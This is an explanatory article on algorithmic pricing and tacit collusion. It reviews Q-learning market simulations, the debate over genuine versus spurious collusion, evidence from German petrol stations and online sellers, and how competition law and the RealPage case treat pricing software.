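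So these firms keep production low without any threat. A firm would earn more by producing more, but its table still assigns high production a lower value, because the firm has mostly tried it when the other firm was producing a lot too. Calvano and colleagues therefore doubt that this is collusion in the economist's sense and suspect a failure to learn the best strategy. Their own agents without memory explored at a rate that didn't depend on the table, which may explain why they priced almost competitively. The two experiments also differ in other ways, such as whether sellers set prices or quantities, so the comparison can't establish that exploration caused the different results.

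When Calvano and colleagues used an exploration rule like Waltman and Kaymak's for their agents with memory, the profit gain was again about 85%. The agents learned four times as fast, but the price wars were milder, and a forced price cut was profitable in more than 15% of sessions.

### Sellers that take turns

Real sellers rarely change their prices at the same moment, so *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein 2018, published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2021) has two Q-learning agents take turns setting prices. Each price stands for two periods, and an agent choosing a new one considers only the other's current price. This also makes learning easier, since with seven possible prices each agent's Q-table needs just 49 entries.

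The products are identical and cost nothing to make, so the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Sellers that fully cooperate charge 0.5 and earn 0.125 each per period. Klein's competitive benchmark is a cycle of repeated undercutting that brings in about 0.061, which is more demanding than zero profit.

After 500,000 periods of learning, 667 of 1,000 runs had ended in a collusive equilibrium, with profits above the benchmark and neither agent able to gain by changing its policy. In 241 of them, the agents charged the full monopoly price. Klein then forced a price cut in those 241 runs. Prices spiralled down, the agent that made the cut lost more than it gained, and within a few periods the price was back at the monopoly level. In each run, one of the agents jumped straight back up, although the recovery looks gradual when averaged across runs.

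With 25 possible prices, hardly any runs reached an equilibrium. The agents undercut each other in small steps until one raised its price sharply and the descent began again. Economists call this an Edgeworth cycle, and researchers have observed similar patterns at petrol stations. The same agent made the costly jump every time, and the other profited from it. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark even though one agent could have done better with another policy. High average prices are therefore a more robust finding in this market than stable collusion.

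### More sellers and less orderly markets

Calvano and colleagues also varied their own market. The table gives the average profit gain for some of these variations, with the learning parameters unchanged.

| Change to the baseline | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's cost reduced from 1 to 0.25 | 71% |
| Large random changes in demand | 70% |
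| Identical products | 77% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| Third seller that enters and leaves at random | 57–58% |
| Memory of two periods instead of one | 57% |

Theory predicts that collusion is harder with more sellers, but part of the decline comes from how the algorithms learn. With four sellers, the table has more than 750,000 entries, and the same amount of exploration covers it much less thoroughly. When three sellers explored more and updated their tables more gradually, the profit gain rose from 64% to 75%. In early laboratory experiments, human sellers who could not communicate often colluded in pairs, rarely in threes and almost never in fours. Some later experiments found more collusion in larger groups.

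The threat of a price war can't be the whole reason prices stayed high in the markets in the last two rows. When a third seller came and went, or when the algorithms had a longer memory, a forced price cut was unprofitable in only about 44% of sessions, yet prices were still well above the competitive level.

### Slow learning and unfamiliar rivals

With parameters in the middle of the grid, the agents took an average of 850,000 periods to learn, or about eight years if prices change every five minutes. With the more thorough exploration used in the detailed analysis, they took over 1.5 million periods. *Artificial Collusion*, an analysis of how Q-learning works in such markets, argues that the algorithm reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales too long to matter to a firm.

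Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but point out that profits began to rise long before the agents had finished learning, and that methods which update many entries at once could be faster. A firm could also train its program first in a simulation, where a whole session takes only a few seconds of computing time.

To test whether the training carried over to new rivals, the researchers re-paired trained agents and switched off exploration. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. Each agent had learned to coordinate with one particular rival, much as the wrestlers trained by self-play had learned to handle one kind of opponent. The new pairs recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, but to a somewhat lower profit gain than before. With exploration switched back on, they reached 84%.

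All the agents in these tests used the same learning method. Giving the two sellers different values of α or β reduced the profit gain only slightly, to between 77% and 82%, but Calvano and colleagues leave open what would happen if different kinds of algorithm competed.

### What economists and regulators had expected

High prices were an emergent strategy in all three experiments, since each agent was rewarded only for its own profit. They were less clearly unanticipated. Klein traces the debate to legal scholars who warned in 2016 that pricing algorithms might learn to keep prices high by themselves. Others thought this far-fetched. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in 2017 that automated systems reaching a meeting of minds was "still science fiction", though she wanted regulators to be ready for it. Several economists argued that sellers have to settle on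 one of many possible high prices and on how to defend it, and that in practice they can't do this without talking to each other.

Calvano and colleagues tested a possibility that people were already debating. In an early version of their paper, revised in January 2019, they describe the prevailing view that tacit collusion is "illusory and practically impossible to achieve", but they don't say that they held this view or that the main result surprised them. Their result contradicts what many economists expected of sellers in general. The clearest statement of surprise by the designers of an experiment is still Waltman and Kaymak's remark about firms that colluded without any way to punish one another.

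## Do the algorithms collude or fail to learn?

Hardly anyone disputes that Q-learning agents end up charging high prices in simulated markets, but researchers disagree about why. In the 2020 experiment, Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents learn to punish price cuts, which makes the cuts unprofitable. Their critics argue that price cuts would often be profitable but the agents never learn this. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, a reply to some of these critics, call the first case genuine collusion and the second spurious. The distinction matters for bringing prices down, because a rule against programs that punish rivals would not affect sellers that overlook profitable price cuts.

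### Learning from prices never charged

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, removed every possibility of punishment and still got high prices. Two sellers offer identical products that cost 2 to make. Customers buy one unit in total, from the cheaper seller, if its price is at most 10. The sellers don't remember earlier prices and give no weight to future profit, so in equilibrium they should charge barely more than 2.

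One version of the agent updates only the table entry for the price it charged. Across 100 runs, the median price was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06. The other version also calculates what every other price would have earned against the rival's price, and updates all the entries. All 100 runs of this version settled at 2.13, after about 105 periods.

The first kind of agent can get stuck at a high price. Each update moves an entry a tenth of the way towards the latest profit. Suppose both sellers charge 8, split the customers and earn 3 each. Charging 7.9 would earn 5.9, but the agent may have tried 7.9 earlier and sold nothing because its rival charged less. Fourteen such periods would reduce the entry for 7.9 from 12 to 2.7. Since 2.7 is less than 3, the agent stays at 8 and never learns that 7.9 has become profitable. An agent that updates every entry would raise the one for 7.9 to about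 3.06 after a single period with its rival at 8. It would then undercut its rival.

Calvano and colleagues blame the way these agents explore. Asker's team set every initial value estimate between 10 and 20, higher than any profit the agents could earn. The agents therefore tried one price after another as each earned less than estimated, but never experimented at random. A standard textbook warns against this method, called optimistic initialisation, where the environment keeps changing, as it does when a rival is learning.

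Calvano's team compared optimistic initialisation with random exploration in a similar market with a cost of 1 and a maximum price of 2. Agents without memory again ended up with high prices under optimistic initialisation, but with random exploration they almost always settled on 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. The same contrast appeared among agents that could remember the last prices but hardly valued future profit. With random exploration, prices rose only when agents both remembered the last prices and valued future profit. Those agents earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit and responded to forced price cuts with price wars.

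This is a good answer to the claim that Q-learning produces high prices regardless of what the agents can remember, but it doesn't fully settle how much random exploration is enough. Asker and colleagues had also added random experiments to their optimistic agents, for twice as long as learning normally took, and prices came down only somewhat. Prices fell much more when the learning rule took into account that customers don't buy less when the price falls. An agent that sells one unit at 8 can then infer that it would have sold at least one at 7.

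Asker's team expects any sophisticated pricing program to use this basic knowledge, since shopkeepers have it. Calvano's team replies that calculating the profit from prices the program didn't charge requires information about the market, so a program that does this is no longer learning entirely by itself.

### Estimates that outlive the experiments

Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, challenges the 2020 experiment. All the agents explore heavily at first, so each one estimates the value of its prices while its rival is choosing at random. They then reduce their exploration at the same time. The early estimates are wrong for a rival that has stopped experimenting, but they change slowly, and an agent that rarely experiments may never discover that it could gain by charging less.

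In that market, a seller whose rival picks its price at random earns the most by charging 1.58, according to *Artificial Collusion*, while the Nash price is 1.47. If both agents made this initial error and stayed at 1.58, their profit gain would be about 38%. That is a large gain for two sellers making no threats, but the agents reached 85%, so the later stages of learning must matter too.

Lambin also reports that the agents price above the competitive level when they have no memory, and argues that this refutes the claim of genuine collusion. Whether it does depends on how far above that level they price. Calvano's team had found a profit gain of 18.5% without memory, which is compatible with punishment accounting for most of the gain when the agents have memory. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, likewise traced apparent collusion to imperfect exploration, in their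 case among agents that operate batteries.

Lambin argues that simultaneous experiments and slow learning also produce the apparent price wars, so the price wars don't cause the high prices. Consistent with this, Epivent and Lambin (2024) had found in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* that a price war follows an agent's price increase as well as a price cut. Some agents even settled on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and punished departures from them.

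Calvano and colleagues reply that punishing a price rise is compatible with genuine collusion. A textbook trigger strategy punishes any departure from the agreed price, including increases. But they admit it is puzzling that agents learn this by trial and error, since a rival's higher price does not harm them.

### What the price wars deter

The most thorough test so far is *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, an October 2026 study of 1,024 pairs of trained agents with learning switched off. When one agent raised its price to the monopoly level for a single period, its rival lowered its price from about 1.78 to 1.51 in 960 of the pairs. Prices then recovered, as they do after one agent cuts its price.

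The recovery is weak evidence of a deliberate return to cooperation. Once both policies are fixed, each of the 225 possible price pairs leads to exactly one next pair, so prices must eventually reach a constant pair or a repeating cycle. In 914 of the trained pairs of agents, all 225 starting points led to the same constant pair or cycle, so prices would have returned there after any disturbance. Even pairs of agents with random tables returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, though they took 14 steps on average, compared with five for the trained pairs.

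The initial drop in price matters more because that is what costs the deviating seller money. Here the study confirms part of the original claim. A one-period cut, after which the agent goes back to its old policy, was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. The cut itself earned an extra 0.035 on average, but the price war that followed cost 0.208.

A seller can also keep deviating instead of returning to its old policy, though. The researchers calculated the best plan against each agent's frozen rival with this option allowed, and these plans raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Calvano's team had reported that its agents gave up only 0.2% of achievable profit. The researchers explain the difference by interpreting the older figure as a test of single-step changes at the prices the agents had settled on. Five pairs trained by the original stopping rule left a smaller gap of 10.4%, but that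 is too few pairs to estimate the effect of longer training.

So the price wars would deter a seller that tries one price cut and gives up, but not one that can plan against its rival's fixed responses. The second test is the right one for the claim that neither side could do better, but it is severe, because a real seller wouldn't have its rival's complete table, and a rival that was still learning might change its responses as soon as someone exploited them.

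In another test, the researchers matched each agent with an opponent that cooperates until the agent undercuts it and then charges the Nash price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the agents had undercut it. This is weaker evidence about punishment than it may seem, because a frozen agent cannot tell such an opponent from a harmless one before undercutting it. But it does show that the agents' cooperation depends on the particular partner. Pairing agents from separate runs also showed this, with the average price falling from 67% of the way between the Nash and monopoly prices to 13%.

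### Too slow, and too alike

In *Artificial Collusion* (*Management Science*), Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel object that Q-learning is too slow for the result to matter to a firm, even if the collusion were genuine. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, a profit 100 periods away is worth 0.6% of the same profit today, and the agents in the 2020 experiment needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn.

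The 2022 version of *Artificial Collusion* reduces the market to two prices, the Nash price and the monopoly price, to see why learning is so slow. With two prices, an agent that remembers one period has only 16 possible policies, so the researchers could check every pair. While the rival still picks many prices at random, always charging the Nash price is the only equilibrium. One of the two cooperative equilibria, "win-stay, lose-shift", appears only once the chance of picking a random price falls below 29%, which happened after 12,308 periods in the simulations.

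By then the agents have mostly learned to charge the low price. To discover that high prices pay, they typically have to try the high price in the same period. The chance of that is about 2% when the equilibrium first appears and below 0.01% by period 40,000. In the end, 41% of runs reached win-stay, lose-shift, and about 53% ended in pairs of policies that were not an equilibrium. Making exploration fade ten times as fast saved time but reduced the share of runs with a collusive equilibrium from 46% to 16%.

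The second objection is that both sellers have to use the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, and start at the same moment. Den Boer and his co-authors think that so much matching would itself suggest a cartel agreement. They also found that the first alternative pricing rule they tried did better than Q-learning, so a firm would have a reason to switch. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, in *Collusion by mistake*, similarly found that certain more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones, and they suggest that better algorithms could sometimes reduce the problem.

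Both objections have partial answers. In the 2020 experiment, the profit gain was almost as high when the two agents had different learning settings, so the settings don't have to match exactly. Calvano and colleagues also point to work by Kevin Frick, in which agents that learn a policy directly, alongside estimates of future profit, came to collude much faster than Q-learners. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that neural-network agents start raising prices as soon as they can, and that some runs converge to cooperation.

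Other learning methods don't reliably have this effect. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) reports no tacit collusion by a neural-network agent trained with policy gradient, which adjusts the probabilities of the agent's actions without a table of values. This held in all of the many configurations tried, although a Q-learning agent did collude in the same environment. Replacing Q-learning with a newer method can therefore speed up collusion or prevent it.

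### How independent learners fall into step

The simulations show what happens but don't prove why, and several groups have looked for the mechanism in simpler games. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza study agents that play the prisoner's dilemma without memory. Each agent keeps separate estimates of the value of cooperating and defecting, and experiments independently of the other. The agents can't punish each other, and defecting is always the better move, but they can still spend most of their time cooperating.

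While both agents cooperate, their estimates for cooperation stay high. Each occasionally tries defecting and earns a high reward, so its estimate for defection rises too, until one agent switches. The other then earns little by cooperating and soon switches as well. Now both defect and earn little, and their estimates for defection fall quickly because the agents update them almost every round. They rarely try cooperating, so their estimates for cooperation still largely reflect the period when both cooperated. Before long, both agents' estimates are higher for cooperation than for defection, and they return to cooperating.

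Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents experiment independently, but their estimates are linked because each agent's payoff depends on what both do. The mechanism requires estimates that update at different speeds. If an agent explores 10% of the time by picking one of two actions at random, it plays the less attractive action in only 5% of rounds, so it updates its estimate for that action one-nineteenth as often as for the other. The researchers prove that algorithms which update all their estimates at the same speed avoid the cycle. This explains why Asker's agents competed once they learned from every possible price.

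### From constant defection to Pavlov

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque, Calvano and colleagues, 2025) supports the view that the algorithms collude. It proves that Q-learners with one round of memory can move from constant defection to a cooperative equilibrium in which neither agent gains by defecting. The equilibrium policy is win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov. The table shows what an agent does next under Pavlov and two other policies.

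| Last round | Always defect | Lose-shift | Pavlov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | defect | defect | cooperate |
| Both defected | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Only the agent cooperated | defect | defect | defect |
| Only the other cooperated | defect | defect | defect |

Under Pavlov, an agent cooperates if the two made the same move last time and defects otherwise. If one of two Pavlov players defects, both defect in the next round and then both cooperate again. The punishment lasts a single round, so it deters defection only if the lost cooperation is worth more than the gain. With T for the payoff from exploiting a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection, this requires

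γ > (T − R) / (R − P).

In the two-price market, the right-hand side is (0.368 − 0.3375) / (0.3375 − 0.223), or about 0.27, so fairly impatient sellers could sustain it. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, the right-hand side is (5 − 3) / (3 − 1) = 1, so one round of punishment is never enough, because γ is below 1.

The proof follows the agents through the columns of the table from left to right. At first both always defect, and their estimate of the value of defecting after mutual defection falls towards what it really earns. The estimate for cooperating in that situation started above this level, so it eventually becomes the larger of the two and both agents cooperate. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they are now playing lose-shift. This lowers their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation until cooperating looks better there too, and from then on they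 play Pavlov.

The proof assumes a strict form of self-play in which both players share one Q-table. When the preferred action changes, it changes for both at once, so without exploration neither ever cooperates alone. If two firms had separate tables, one would usually switch to cooperation first, and its estimate for cooperation would fall again while its rival kept defecting. Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to agents that explore, provided they learn slowly enough, and observe similar behaviour with neural networks. The simulations in *Artificial Collusion*, where each agent has its own table, suggest that separate learners can also reach Pavlov but often don't.

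The starting values must also be optimistic, within limits. Calvano's 2023 reply attributed spurious collusion to optimistic values, but here they lead to an equilibrium in which the algorithms punish defection. Knowing how an algorithm explores is therefore not enough to tell which kind of collusion it will produce.

### Near-monopoly prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, prove that high prices can arise without threats even when sellers maximise their own profit, which both camps tend to assume is impossible. In their simplest market, two sellers with no costs compete for one buyer, who takes the lower price and will pay up to 1. The first seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which guarantees that in the long run it earns about as much as the best single price would have earned against the same rival prices. The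 second seller chooses a fixed lottery over prices, which can't contain a threat because it never reacts to anything.

Suppose the second seller draws its price so that the chance of a price of at least p is 1/(e·p), for every p from 1/e to 1, where e is about 2.718. If the first seller charges just under p, it wins the buyer with that probability and earns about

p × 1/(e·p) = 1/e ≈ 0.37,

whatever p is. A slight adjustment to the lottery makes prices just below 1 the most profitable choice, and the first seller's algorithm then learns to charge them. The second seller makes the sale whenever it draws a lower price, and its average earnings also come to 1/e. The buyer therefore pays 2/e on average, or about 74% of the monopoly price, when competition would have brought the price close to zero.

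The 74% matches what Arunachaleswaran and colleagues find numerically, but the lower bounds they prove are much smaller. They also prove that, with a stricter kind of no-regret algorithm, there is a lottery such that neither seller gains by switching to another strategy.

If the second seller always charged 0.99, the first seller's algorithm would learn to undercut it. This could be seen as a threat, but the algorithm would undercut because it was profitable, and nobody would have to build in a punishment. The result also depends on one seller committing to an algorithm and the other choosing its prices knowing that. When both use common no-regret algorithms in this market, prices converge to the competitive level. The theorem shows that banning threats would not guarantee low prices, but it doesn't explain the 2020 experiment, in which both agents learned in the same way.

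### Sellers that change prices at different times

If high prices come from agents learning in step, they should fall when the agents act at different moments. Two papers from 2026 test this with sellers that each change their prices independently at random times. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) found that this timing reduces collusion between Q-learners, especially those without memory. That fits the explanations by Lambin and by Banchio and Mantegazza, which concern memoryless agents. For agents that remember their rival's prices, the effect depends on what information they have.

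In *Failure Modes of Deep Multi-Agent RL in Asynchronous Pricing*, Murthy and Pandey (2026) used neural networks that can choose any price in a range. Their index is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Timing | Price index |
|---|---|
| Both sellers change prices together | 0.69 |
| Each changes its price at random times | 0.36 |
| Random times, and a delay in seeing the rival's price | 0.28 |

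Random timing cut the index by 48%. The index measures prices, so these figures aren't comparable with the profit gains in the previous section. Murthy and Pandey estimate that an index based on profit would be about 0.15 to 0.20 higher. They ran each condition only five times, with two sellers, and note that longer training might let agents find ways to collude despite the delay. They describe the rise to a high, steady price in the first condition as a sign of reward and punishment, but spurious collusion would also produce a high, steady price.

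Setting prices at different times doesn't always prevent collusion. Klein's sellers never moved at the same moment, and many still reached the monopoly price. But they took turns in a fixed order, so each could always see and respond to the other's last move, a regularity that random clocks remove.

### What each side concedes

Both sides accept that the simulated prices are high. The prices may also be higher than people would charge. Werner (2025) ran the same market with human participants and found that with two sellers, prices tended to rise with the number of algorithms. With three sellers, algorithms weakened competition if most firms used an algorithm and the human sellers were inexperienced.

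Calvano's team concedes that spurious collusion exists and that high prices alone don't prove that algorithms punish price cuts. Agents that learn from every possible price charge much less than agents that learn only from the price they charged, but Asker's team acknowledges that they still price above the competitive level if they remember past prices and value future profit. Asker and colleagues attribute part of this markup to the lower profits the agents expect after a price cut, as in the theory of collusion. They also conclude that a significant part has nothing to do with punishment, based on a comparison with agents that can't react to past prices. Threats and faulty learning can therefore both raise prices in the same market.

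*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* accepts that the price wars make a simple one-period price cut unprofitable, and that agents that keep learning can rebuild high prices with a new rival. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel see no immediate reason for alarm about Q-learning, but they think it should certainly be possible to build a well-performing algorithm that learns to collude. They support competition authorities that study the question.

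## Pricing software in real markets and under competition law

Researchers can read a simulated agent's table and force it to cut its price, but when they study real sellers, they usually see only the prices and often have to guess which sellers use software. German petrol stations provide some of the best evidence because their prices are public and pricing software became widely available to them in a single year. Margins rose in small markets where every station seems to have adopted it. Competition law is poorly equipped to deal with this because it prohibits agreements between rivals, and two programs may keep prices high without one.

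### Petrol stations in Germany

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied the German retail gasoline market after pricing software spread through it in 2017. Vendors say such software uses machine learning, trains on past prices, sales and costs, and keeps adjusting to new data. There was no public list of the stations that bought it, so the researchers inferred adoption from how each station's prices moved.

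Clark and Ershov, two members of the team, describe the method in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), which has the same main title as the team's paper. The team measured how many times a day a station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to a rival's change, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each measure, they tested week by week whether the station behaved differently before and after, and took the week with the strongest result as the best candidate for a break. A station counted as an adopter if its best candidates for at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this condition.

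Most of the breaks fell in the summer of 2017, when, according to the vendors' promotional material, the software became widely available. This timing supports the test's results, because the test uses only data on how each station behaved. But a new manager could also change several pricing habits in the same month, so the list of adopters probably contains some mistakes.

Comparing the margins of adopters and other stations would be misleading. A station might buy software because it expects local competition to change, which would have affected its margin even without the software. The researchers therefore used an instrument, a variable that affects whether a station adopts but has no other influence on its margin. They chose the brand headquarters' decision to adopt, since headquarters may help its stations pay for new technology. They couldn't observe that decision either, so they approximated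 it by the share of the brand's stations that had adopted.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the stations of an eager brand are 50 percentage points more likely to adopt than those of a reluctant one, and that their margins rise by 0.6 cents a litre more. If the brand matters only through adoption, then adoption raises a station's margin by

0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 cents a litre.

The estimate would be wrong if brands eager to adopt pricing software had made other changes at the same time, such as taking pricing decisions away from their stations.

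By this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but only at stations with competitors. In markets with two or three stations, the effect depended on how many adopted.

| Market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | no increase |
| Two or three stations, only some adopt | no increase |
| Two or three stations, all adopt | almost 40% |

The last figure is relative to markets where no station adopted pricing software. A margin is the pump price minus the wholesale cost, so the pump price rose by much less than 40%. If a station buys a litre for €1.32 and sells it for €1.40, a 40% higher margin adds about 3 cents to the price, or roughly 2%.

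The percentages in the table come from Clark and Ershov's summary of the version accepted by the *Journal of Political Economy*. A 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues estimated an average increase of 9%, and 28% in two-station markets where both stations had adopted. The announcement for a later talk by Ershov, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gives 30% for markets with two or three stations. The pattern is the same in all three sources, so it deserves more confidence than the exact size of the effect.

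The most plausible explanation is that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped stations predict demand, a station without competitors should also have benefited, as should a lone adopter in a two-station market. The stations' responses to each other also support this explanation. Where all of them adopted the software, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to respond to a price increase. This weakens competition because a seller gains little from a price cut that its rival matches at once.

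### Software that nobody could inspect

The study cannot show that the programs learned this behaviour. A program could match every price cut by following one fixed rule, and the researchers did not observe which software any station used. According to the economist Harrington (2024), many German stations adopted software from one vendor, a2i Systems. If neighbouring stations used the same product, its vendor could have coordinated their prices centrally, whereas two different products would have had to adapt to each other. For this reason, Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of the software. They say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the vendors or petrol brands.

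The best hint of learning is that margins began to rise only about a year after adoption, according to Econlife (2020), which reported on an early draft. A fixed rule for matching price cuts should work almost immediately, while agents that learn by trial and error need time. But managers may have taken months to trust the software, although vendors say that most customers let it run without human intervention. The abstract of the published version doesn't mention the delay.

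### Online sellers and the nightly price rise

The evidence from online shops concerns simpler programs. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* follows sellers that start using repricing tools, which automatically adjust a seller's price in response to its competitors. At first these tools increased competition, as sellers that adopted one cut their prices by 16.93% on average and market prices fell by 9.67%.

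To escape the price war, the companies that make the tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that competitors will follow. Suppose two sellers have undercut each other down to $12, and one of them raises its price to $20 overnight. If the other's tool always charges a cent less than its rival, it goes up to $19.99, and the two slowly undercut each other again. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted such a strategy.

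The two averages nearly cancel out. If both applied to the same market, the price would end up at

(1 − 0.0967) × 1.114 ≈ 1.006

times its original level. Fisher (2025), in an article on antitrust policy, argues that the lower prices algorithms produce in real markets are short-lived and give way to higher ones. Musolff's averages support the first half of that claim better than the second. Price cycles were also still rare in the data, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool. They could become much more common, though, and the model that fits the data best implies that the average price over a cycle is the monopoly price.

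The cycles resemble those of Klein's simulated sellers, but the resets are not an emergent strategy. The software's makers built them in to avoid a price war.

### The book that cost 23 million dollars

Fixed rules can still produce results nobody wants. In 2011, a colleague of the biologist Michael Eisen tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology, on Amazon. As Eisen recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, used copies started at $35.54 and the two new ones at $1,730,045.91.

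Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were basing their prices on each other's. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath charged 99.83% of bordeebook's price, and bordeebook charged about 127% of profnath's. Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon* gives the second ratio more exactly, as 1.270589. Once both sellers had updated their prices, each price had therefore been multiplied by

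0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268,

a rise of almost 27%. When profnath was asking $1.73 million, bordeebook's rule gave a price of about $2.2 million. Ten more rounds would take that to about $23.7 million, which matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. At that point profnath noticed and brought the price down.

Each rule makes sense on its own. A seller that wants to be the cheapest only has to price its copy slightly below its rival's. A seller without a copy in stock could charge 27% more than its rival, buy the rival's copy when an order came in and keep the difference. The prices kept rising because the product of the two ratios was greater than 1. If profnath had charged 75% of bordeebook's price, the product would have been about 0.95 and both prices would have fallen toward zero.

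Neither program learned anything or had a reward, and together they contained only two multiplications. Judging by profnath's correction, the escalation was still a surprise, because each seller knew only its own rule. Anyone who saw both rules could have predicted it with simple arithmetic.

### Higher prices without collusion

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports substantial evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices in practice, while *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) calls direct evidence on algorithms and collusion scarce. Both can be right, because software can raise prices without collusion. Brown and MacKay, whose work both papers cite, found that all sellers' prices rise when some sellers have faster pricing technology than others. If one shop can change its prices every hour and another only once a week, the slower shop has less reason to cut prices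 because it knows its rival will beat any cut within the hour. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) likewise argues that a single firm with a superior algorithm can cause higher prices in a competitive market.

*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* studies large batteries that sell electricity in Australia. Their owners often leave the bidding to outside software providers. The paper identifies by hand which provider bid for each battery and combines this with public data on bids and prices at five-minute intervals. It measures the concentration of providers in each region as the sum of their squared market shares, which is 1 for a single provider and 0.25 for four equal ones. Where concentration was higher, local bids moved together more closely and the average bid varied more within a day. A provider that gives all its customers the same forecasts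 could produce this effect without trying to coordinate them.

Sellers also choose whether to use an algorithm. In a laboratory experiment, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could let a program set their prices, and in one version they could override it. Many did, but fewer did so as they gained experience. Prices were higher in the first series of rounds when participants gave up control entirely, and then fell. Simulations in which every seller uses an algorithm may therefore exaggerate the risk of collusion, though petrol retailers have more to gain from automation than people in a laboratory.

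### Why competition law looks for an agreement

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing but stop short of an agreement. Under either rule, a seller may watch its rival's prices and decide for itself not to undercut them, even if the rival does the same and customers end up paying as much as they would to a cartel. Rules against monopolisation or abuse of dominance cover firms that act alone, but mainly those with great market power.

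According to Clark and Ershov, competition authorities have focused on communication between firms because they can rarely be certain that collusion caused a high price, and they can't observe the pricing rules people follow in their heads. It is also hard to say what a court should order firms to do instead, since a fuel station owner who knows that the station across the road will match any price cut can't be expected to forget it.

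Two Q-learning agents like those in Calvano's simulations, bought separately and trained only on their owners' profits, would therefore probably be lawful in both systems. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm's unilateral adoption of pricing software violates competition statutes in few jurisdictions. They point out that investigators can read a program's pricing rule, unlike a human seller's. Some economists have proposed banning pricing rules that make collusion more likely, and authorities could also test a program in simulated markets before anyone uses it. A program that punished price cuts to keep prices high would fail such a test. But matching a rival's lower price is also normal competition, and in some simulations in the previous section, prices rose without any punishment.

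European institutions have considered changes to the law. In 2018, Germany's Monopoly Commission, an independent advisory body, suggested that if algorithms proved to make markets more collusive, firms accused of prohibited conduct might have to show that their software had not contributed to it. It also raised the possibility of liability for the outside experts who supply the software. Oxera's *The risks of using algorithms in business* (2020) reports that the European Commission named tacit collusion through algorithms that year as a possible target for a proposed power to investigate whole markets. The Digital Markets Act, which followed, deals with large online platforms and contains no such general power.

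### RealPage and the shared vendor

The main American cases concern a different arrangement, in which competitors give their data to the same vendor. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to the lawsuit described in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026), landlords gave RealPage nonpublic data on the flats coming onto the market, the rents they charged and the discounts they offered, and RealPage used this data to recommend rents and encouraged landlords to accept its recommendations automatically. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, the Justice Department also alleged that the software had features to limit rent decreases and that RealPage hosted meetings where competing property managers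 shared sensitive information.

Lawyers call this pattern hub-and-spoke, with the vendor as the hub and its customers as the spokes. It leaves evidence that independent algorithms don't, such as contracts, a flow of confidential data, and possibly an understanding among landlords that their rivals were taking part. It doesn't require a program that discovers collusion by itself. If the allegations are true, aligning rents was a purpose of the product, so the alignment was predictable.

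Economists can help establish whether there was such an understanding. Harrington proposes a test of whether a vendor's customers coordinated their decisions to adopt its software. If they did, their average price should rise with the number of adopters, whereas it should not depend on that number if each decided independently. The results may be hard to interpret, though. Margins at the German stations rose only when every station in a small market adopted, and programs that had learned to collude would presumably produce the same pattern without any coordinated decision. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* cites some direct evidence about rents, a 2026 study in which Calder-Wang and Kim found that a common rental algorithm takes competitors' profits into account, as an owner of several competing buildings would.

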